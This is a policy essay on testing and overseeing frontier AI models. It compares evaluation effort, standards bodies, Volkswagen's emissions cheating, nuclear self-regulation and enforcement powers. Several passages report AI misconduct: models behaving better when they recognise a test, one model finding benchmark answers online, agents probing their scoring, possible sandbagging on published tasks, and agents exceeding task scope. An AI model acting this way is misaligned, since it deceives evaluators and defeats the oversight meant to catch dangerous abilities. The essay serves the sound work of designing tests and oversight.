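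The report should give each score along with the time and effort behind it, because differences in these may make two scores on the same tasks mean quite different things. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment to fit. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The AI Security Institute allowed one to two weeks for its lightest, fully automated level of testing, including checks and reporting, and several weeks for the deepest.

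### One model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a standard requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half of 50 hacking tasks. The numbers here are invented. One evaluator gives the model a single attempt at each task. Another gives it ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds. If the model has a chance *p* of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is

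1 − (1 − *p*)^10

For a task with a 20% chance per attempt, this comes to about 89%.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Chance per attempt | Expected solved with one attempt | Expected solved with ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 90% | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Medium | 20 | 20% | 4.0 | 17.9 |
| Hard | 20 | 1% | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| **Total** | **50** | | **13.2 (26%)** | **29.8 (60%)** |

The model scores well below the threshold in the first test and well above it in the second. Luck would typically move either score by only about four percentage points. Nearly all of the difference comes from the medium tasks, which the model can do but usually fails on the first try.

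Other kinds of effort would also raise the score. For example, if a debugging tool doubled the model's chance of success on the medium tasks, its score with one attempt would rise from 26% to 34%. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so extra attempts probably help less than the formula implies.

The right number of attempts depends on the threat. Ten may be too few to represent a criminal looking for a flaw in a program on his own computer, since he can try thousands of times, but an attacker whose first mistake sets off an alarm gets only one. If a standard sets the tasks and the threshold but not how much effort the test requires, whoever runs the test can choose the result. A developer that wants to avoid the safeguards will prefer a less thorough test, and an evaluator with four days may not have time for a more thorough one.

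### Europe's standards for the AI Act

The Commission asked Europe's two main standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act. They gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, which adopts international standards where it can and writes the rest, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

The work has gone slowly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus.

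One finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work rather than what its model can do. The standards bodies adopted it in July 2026, and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The wider programme is for "high-risk" systems, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), such as software that screens job applicants. It therefore offers little yet for testing a frontier model's hacking ability. Europe relies on its code of practice for frontier models.

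In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies. A headcount cannot show who wrote which clause, and some of those people know the technology better than anyone else available. But the work takes years of meetings, which Microsoft can staff more easily than a consumer group can. A later complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's own institutions, concerned the committee's transparency and its mix of experts.

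### The American and British institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has tested models under voluntary agreements with five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) objects that the center describes itself as industry's main contact in government rather than as an independent evaluator.

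The center is also very small. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press story in N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. METR's donors recently pledged about seven times the center's annual budget. The center hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. It also stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular models, and in August Congress began asking why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that the staff now report to the White House. Critics fear that officials there could soften or suppress findings, while others hope the move will bring more money and attention.

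The center still produces guidance, and in October it and two security agencies published a list of voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the guidance's definition of a "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. Incidents in which a hacker tricked the agent into these actions do not count. The definition is a modest but useful step, because regulators can't compare companies' incident reports if the companies count different things.

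The White House finished its own voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but did not release the document, the measures it uses or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Courts and insurers cannot rely on the framework as a standard while its contents remain unpublished.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and has been more open about its methods. It has no legal power to make a developer take a test. It created Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which makes it easier for others to repeat a test in the same way. In an early account of its work, the institute said the science was too young for an outside evaluator to certify a model as safe. Nguyen and colleagues took much the same view in 2026 and said any new standards body should state plainly that its first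 results are provisional.

### The standards body Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers pay for FINRA and generally have to belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it.

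The new body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as frontier. This avoids the problems of a threshold based on computing power, but it gives developers who want to avoid scrutiny a reason to make their models score badly. Hassabis thinks the label would carry significant prestige, which might weaken that incentive. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, wherever it was developed. Industry would provide most of the money. Developers would help write the first tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret.

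Hassabis wanted the U.S.-led watchdog running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The Trump administration considered a similar plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

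Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to go ahead without the government. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a report in The Information that they hoped to launch a standards body by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has explained how it would enforce them. OpenAI had already confirmed that the three companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

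This version lacks the two features that give FINRA its authority. A broker can't simply leave FINRA, and the SEC can overrule it. Nothing would oblige Meta to join this body, and ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected common safety standards for the industry. The three founding companies would also set the tests for their own models, whereas FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber those from the industry. When AI companies offered the G7 countries a shared role in standards earlier in the summer, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting, provided that governments and civil society took part and the results were enforceable. The same conditions would improve this plan.

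Developers' help is still useful, because they know things about their models that no official does. They could suggest tasks and point out broken ones, leaving people with no stake in the result to set the thresholds and the required effort.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Even a well-written test loses value if the company can prepare for it. American regulators used to test new cars' exhaust in a laboratory by running each car on rollers through a fixed, published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's diesels passed because software in the engine's computer recognized the official test from the steering, speed, running time and air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls properly during the test and turned them down on the road.

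In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars in ordinary driving. They expected American diesels to be clean. Using portable instruments carried in the cars, the engineers found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which suggested that the instruments worked and that the limit could be met.

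Volkswagen blamed technical faults and offered a software update. California's regulator then changed the laboratory test slightly by repeating one part of it, and the car's emissions climbed. Regulators refused to approve the next year's models without an explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted the fraud, which involved about 11 million cars worldwide.

Within days, the Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it might test any car under other normal driving conditions. The EU, which had been working on a road test before the scandal, began requiring one for new models in September 2017. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, but the EU later reduced that multiple.

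Fraud explained only part of the gap between laboratory and road emissions. Many other makers' diesels also passed in the laboratory but emitted several times the limit on the road, often because engineers had designed them for the test's narrow conditions. A road test catches both kinds of car without the regulator having to prove that anyone meant to cheat. AI developers can likewise train a model, deliberately or not, on material that resembles a well-known test, which raises its score more than it improves its behaviour.

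### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that detected emissions tests, but an AI model can develop evaluation awareness without anyone intending it, because its training data includes a great deal about AI testing and because staged situations often look artificial. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the result misleads the tester, even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and has only learned what people want to see in such situations.

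The *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts published in February 2026, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. In the same month, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research had examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for a few days. The model so often remarked that it was probably being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without much more work. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when models believe nobody is watching.

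A model's awareness that it is being tested can also spoil tests of ability. Anthropic reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6, while answering a public set of 1,266 difficult search questions, had twice worked out which test it was taking and then found the answers online. Two cases barely changed the score, but they mean that test-writers now have to keep their answers from the model as well as from the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were likewise trying to find out how their test was scored.

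Testing still has some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Researchers can also look directly for awareness of being tested. In 2025 Anthropic weakened internal representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to correspond to being in a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more. A testing standard could require evaluators to report how often a model appeared to recognise the test, much as a medical trial reports how many patients guessed they had the placebo.

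### Making tests harder to prepare for

Undisclosed tests are the most obvious remedy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency, launched a programme in July 2026 that will grade models on undisclosed data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A standard can be public while the test questions stay secret, just as learner drivers know which skills the examiner will check but not which streets they will drive down. The White House framework goes too far because it keeps the standard itself secret.

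Developers can fairly complain that if they fail a secret test, they cannot show that the questions were wrong. AI tests often do contain mistakes. OpenAI's own hacking test, for example, included impossible tasks. American banks made a similar complaint about the Federal Reserve's yearly stress tests, which estimate whether large banks could survive a severe recession. The Fed kept the details of its models secret, partly to stop banks from tailoring their investments to them. Banking groups sued in 2024, and the next year the Fed proposed to publish the models. Michael Barr, by then a former vice chair for supervision, voted against the proposal because he thought banks would exploit it.

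An AI regulator could avoid much of this dispute by showing a developer the tasks behind a bad result, letting it challenge them, and then never using them again. The regulator would have to keep paying for new tasks. It would also have to guard its secret tests, because developers may try to obtain them, as KPMG did with the accounting board's confidential inspection plans.

A single test before release doesn't show how a model will behave after its next update, which is a reason to test during development as well. The AI Security Institute suggested testing again when a model in training overtakes the previous best, when a developer adds something significant such as web access, and when outsiders discover better ways to draw out a model's abilities. Evaluators would need inside access that developers have only begun to grant. Logs of a model's ordinary work come closest to measuring how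 it behaves outside tests.

Nguyen and colleagues would go further and certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model at one point in time. They are right that one-time certifications go out of date quickly. But a company can have excellent processes on paper and still produce a dangerous model, just as PIP had an approved quality system while filling its implants with industrial gel. Certification of a company's processes should therefore depend partly on surprise tests of its models.

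A standard also needs regular revision. Before the financial crisis, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which backed much of the American mortgage market, used a stress test whose details it had published in 2001. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) found that the regulator had left key assumptions about defaults unchanged for years while the market deteriorated. Both companies kept passing the test until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008.

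Hassabis suggests updating AI tests every quarter at first and dropping those that have become too easy. That pace seems about right for AI, but it is far too fast for a process like Europe's, which took years to produce a quality-management standard. The slow process could define which threats to test for, the required effort and the reporting rules, while a small technical team replaced the test tasks. An independent reviewer would have to check that the new tasks were not easier on developers than the old ones.

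### Uniform tests or varied ones

If every developer's models take the same test, a regulator can rank them and see whether a danger is growing from year to year. A developer also can't look for an evaluator with an easier test. But every developer will prepare for the same questions, and any danger the test misses will be missed at every company. Federal Reserve officials used to make this argument against publishing their stress-test models, since banks that all adapted to one model would miss the same risks.

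Varied tests are harder to prepare for and more likely to turn up something unexpected, but their results are harder to interpret. If one evaluator finds that a model solves 30% of its hacking tasks and another finds that a rival model solves 45% of a different set, the second model may be more dangerous, or its tasks may have been easier.

Shared equipment reduces this problem. The engineers who exposed Volkswagen drove on different roads in different weather, but they used the same instruments in every car and compared the results with the same legal limit. With the shared testing tools that Nguyen and colleagues propose, AI evaluators could write their own tasks but run them with the same software, record the effort in the same way, and try them on the same older models to find out how hard the tasks are.

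A regulator could also combine the two approaches, using a published set of tasks for every developer and a second set that changes each time and that no developer sees beforehand. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the two sets are equally hard, and a model solves 4 of 40 published tasks on making a dangerous virus but 18 of 40 unseen ones. That difference is too large to be luck. The developer may have trained the model to fail or refuse the published tasks without removing the underlying ability, and the regulator would know to ask about this.

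## What follows a bad finding

When a regulator asks a developer to explain a suspicious test result, there must be a deadline for the answer and a consequence for missing it. Silicon Valley Bank failed with 31 supervisory findings still open, and the engineers who reported faults in Huawei's code could not block any of its products.

The companies that run American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect their plants and press them to improve. INPO has no legal power over anyone, but *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calling INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

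### INPO's ratings

Every company that operates an American nuclear power plant belongs to INPO and pays it dues. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. A team of 15 to 20 people, some on loan from other utilities, watches operators handle simulated emergencies, looks at maintenance and training, and compares what it sees with objectives that are deliberately stricter than the law.

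At the end of the evaluation, the team meets the company's chief executive and rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced). The company has to say what it will do about each problem. INPO puts these commitments in its final report, and the next team checks whether the company kept them. If a company doesn't respond, INPO's president takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then to the company's board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which it had never done to any company by 2007.

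The public doesn't see the ratings, but rival executives have. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO's early years, describes an annual meeting where INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives each company's latest rating, by name. An executive whose plant had scored badly then had to face people whose businesses that plant endangered, because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country.

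The owners also had money at stake in each other's plants, because American law makes them share the cost of a very large accident. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, argues that this "suicide pact" led the industry to create INPO without a government order. The utilities' collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, reads INPO's reports, and James Ellis, a former president of INPO, says insurance rates help hold its members to account. A company that INPO suspended would have trouble getting insurance at all.

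INPO reports that in the early 1980s the typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, according to its figures, the median output was above 91% and most plants had no such shutdowns in a year. The NRC's rules, the equipment and the electricity market also changed over this period, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

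A safer reactor usually earns more, which also gave INPO an advantage that an AI equivalent would lack. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. An AI developer that holds back a model for more testing loses sales, at least in the short run, so peer pressure would have to overcome its financial interest.

### The sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

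In December 1985, an INPO evaluator at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania wrote in his field notes that managers were not doing enough to watch and coach their staff. INPO had recorded a related problem there the year before. The notes are in the NRC's files, attached to a 1988 letter in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted what had happened to his organisation's warnings.

Pate sent extracts from the notes to the chief executive of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant, and INPO gave the plant a 5. The company's executives were so defensive at the meeting to discuss the results that Pate sent a special letter afterwards. In April 1986 he met the two most senior executives privately. In June the government regulator, the NRC, fined the company $200,000 over a series of operators' errors, and in November the NRC's chairman met the chief executive. INPO's next evaluation found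 some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. One witness later described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Six General Electric engineers, whom the utility had hired to make its operators more professional, told the NRC about the problem after the utility's managers had failed to deal with it.

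The shutdown didn't immediately change the executives' attitude. INPO rated the plant 5 again that autumn. When its team presented the results, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to let INPO read its internal investigation of the sleeping operators, and gave way only after Pate insisted.

Pate had briefed a committee of the company's board in August 1987. In January 1988 he wrote to its chairman that the operators' conduct was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and that senior management was at fault. He asked the company to give copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. The company's president resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The NRC allowed a restart in 1989.

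INPO's warnings had gone unheeded for more than two years before the shutdown. For most of that time, INPO sent them to the executives who were responsible for the problem and could most easily dismiss it. Pate's letter reached the board, the insurer and the co-owners only when the plant was closed and losing money every day. Rees considers the NRC essential to INPO's influence, and the Peach Bottom case supports his view.

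The NRC's first punishment, a fine in 1986, had failed too, probably because it was so small. The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, more than a thousand times as much as that fine. A later fine of $1.25 million was the NRC's largest up to then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*, but it was only about 0.5% of the cost of the shutdown. As with the FAA and Boeing, the power to stop work mattered far more than the fines.

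### The price of secrecy

INPO promises its members confidentiality, which makes it easier for them to admit mistakes. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), the NRC's resident inspectors had to read INPO's reports on their plants but could not keep copies or use the reports as a basis for regulatory action. Over two years, the NRC also dropped about 12 public safety notices because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The GAO recommended publishing such notices anyway, since residents near a plant had no other way to learn that the NRC thought a problem might be widespread.

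Public Citizen, a consumer group, compared secret INPO reports with the NRC's public ones. It found a range of problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. An AI regulator could avoid this by letting the industry body keep its conversations private but requiring it to report serious dangers. INPO already has such a duty for defects that federal rules require companies to disclose.

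INPO's membership and the public regulator that backs it both look less secure now. Nieh has justified the NRC's cuts to inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture, which INPO built while the NRC was watching more closely. Several new reactor companies are also reluctant to join INPO. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined its scheme for suppliers. An AI safety body would have the same difficulty with any developer that preferred not to join.

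### The White House Accord

The closest thing American AI companies have to INPO's founding agreement is one page long. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, particularly for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and for models that break into systems themselves.
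2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports from the internal team and the outsiders.

The committee must also "ensure any issues identified are remediated", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is a strength. At Peach Bottom, INPO's findings took years to reach the board, whereas under the accord findings should go to the board from the start.

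If the committee does nothing, however, the accord makes no one else responsible for acting. Mondaq notes that the accord has no penalties, puts no agency in charge, does not require publication, and does not specify what a committee must do about a serious problem. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

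The commitments of 3 December set dates for some of this, but none is a deadline for fixing a problem that an auditor finds. Besides hiring an auditor by 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team and announce how it will put its controls in place. The minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House, as quoted by CNA. An auditor hired at the end of December will have had only a month to work, so the committees will probably rely mostly on the company's own staff for information at their first meetings.

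### Who can act on a finding about AI

Outside the accord, several authorities could act on a bad finding, and developers have also promised to stop work themselves in some circumstances.

| Source of pressure | Who can start it | Most serious consequence | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Restriction or withdrawal of a model, and large fines | In force since August; apparently no fines or restrictions yet |
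| American consumer protection law | The Federal Trade Commission | A binding order, with heavy fines for breaking it | Investigation open |
| California law | The state attorney general | Financial penalties and a court order to change practices | Suit against OpenAI filed in November; no judgment |
| A developer's safety framework | The developer | A halt to training or release | OpenAI has held back a release and paused training |

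**The European Union** has the strongest powers. If the Commission's own evaluation of a model raises serious concern about a large-scale risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An outside evaluator cannot trigger any of this. It would have to persuade the Commission to open a case, perhaps through the Commission's scientific panel, which can send formal alerts about dangerous models. The Commission must then give the developer its preliminary findings and consider the reply before imposing a fine. This is fair but could be slow. Under a separate EU law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it two years later. A frontier developer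 would replace its leading model several times in two years, so the power to restrict a model quickly may be more useful than the power to fine.

**The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)**, the American consumer protection agency, is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expects it to demand documents and testimony from executives. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks that order. Facebook accepted an FTC order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

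This law could give voluntary promises some legal force. A developer that ignores its auditor but tells customers it follows the accord might be deceiving them. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to affect customers' decisions, which would be easier with a bank buying AI agents than with a student using a chatbot. The law also gives a company's lawyers a good reason to keep its promises vague.

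The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the leaders of the administration's new Super Intelligence Force. The group's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due about 120 days after Trump announced the group on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That is around the start of February 2027, just after the accord's last deadline, so the group could say whether the companies had met their deadlines.

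In a suit filed in November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", ITPro reports. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Even if a court treated all 80 alleged incidents as separate violations, the total would be at most $80 million, which OpenAI could easily afford.

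The suit may have more effect through the evidence it uncovers. If it goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. Bonta's lawyers, unlike METR, have not had to agree to leave any questions out. But lawsuits of this size often take years and often end in a settlement, which could leave much of the evidence sealed.

**Developers' own promises** are the quickest to use because nobody has to win a case first. ITPro notes that OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model after finding that it went beyond the scope of its tasks. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had also paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. These decisions show that a developer will sometimes act on a bad finding without being ordered to, even when doing so is expensive.

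A company's leaders decide whether a finding is bad enough to justify a halt, and they can rewrite their promise to halt. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026 and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its reasoning is defensible, since a pause by the most careful company could let less careful ones take the lead. But the promise is now weakest under intense competition, when a company is also most tempted to neglect safety.

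SB 53 partly deals with this by making it a violation for a large developer to break its own published framework. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A regulator could close much of this gap by delaying any weakening of a framework by a few months, so that a company could not rewrite its rules in response to a bad finding.

### For and against voluntary arrangements

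The best argument for voluntary arrangements is speed. If the companies keep to their dates, the accord will produce external auditors about three months after signing, while Illinois's compulsory audits do not begin until 2028. A voluntary body can also change its standards without waiting for a legislature, as INPO did when it raised its expectations of plants over the years.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks Congress is unlikely to act in time and proposes an arrangement that needs no new law. Outside evaluators would work permanently inside the developers. After an incident or an alarming report from the evaluators, a White House official would call the company and tell it what the government wanted. Leicht believes developers would comply because they fear what would happen if they refused. He prefers outside evaluators to government officials because he thinks some distance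 from political power protects the companies.

Leicht admits that he would prefer a proper law. His plan sends a finding to an official who can act on it within hours, which is better than anything else available in the United States. But the official may be busy, may not understand the finding, or may have political reasons to leave the company alone. The evaluator would have no power to stop anything, and the public would never know that the evaluator had called the official.

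Peer pressure has worked in a few industries. The US national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill cited research on a safety programme run by chemical companies. The programme can expel members, but pressure from the executives of leading firms seems to have done more to make the others comply. The commission still concluded that self-policing should supplement government oversight and could not replace it. The offshore oil industry's trade association had written safety standards while campaigning for years against a compulsory safety management system. INPO avoids this conflict by not lobbying for nuclear power. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning should not lobby for its industry either.

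AI companies also compete much more fiercely than nuclear utilities did when they founded INPO. A developer may worry that a rival's accident would bring stricter rules for everyone, but the developer could also win the rival's customers. When the Deepwater commission suggested an equivalent of INPO for oil, the Oil & Gas Journal warned that oil companies would face more serious antitrust problems than regulated utilities did, and would fear exposing their secrets. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to slow development. Chief executives who agreed to put pressure on a reckless competitor could expect another suit. A law could permit such cooperation on safety under a regulator's supervision.

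Voluntary promises also tend to fade when governments change. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained safety commitments from leading AI companies. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep them, and only some explicitly said yes (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). The commitments coincided with real progress on security and testing, though it wasn't clear that they caused it.

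A regulator could keep the candid private conversation that INPO starts with and set a timetable for what happens next. Once a second evaluator had confirmed a serious finding, the chief executive might have seven days to propose a remedy, as in ARI's scenario. If the company had not carried out an adequate remedy after 30 days, the finding would go to the full board, the insurer and the regulator. After 60 days, the company would have to stop using the model for the affected purpose until it had fixed the problem or won an appeal. Each step would happen automatically unless an official gave written reasons for a delay. With a 30-day limit, Philadelphia Electric's board would have heard about Peach Bottom in early 1985, two years before the NRC closed the plant.

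Some findings will be wrong, and stopping a safe model for weeks could cost a developer a great deal. The timetable should therefore start only after a second evaluator has confirmed the finding, and appeals need to be quick. Most findings would not need the timetable. If a signature is missing, for example, the inspector can ask for it.
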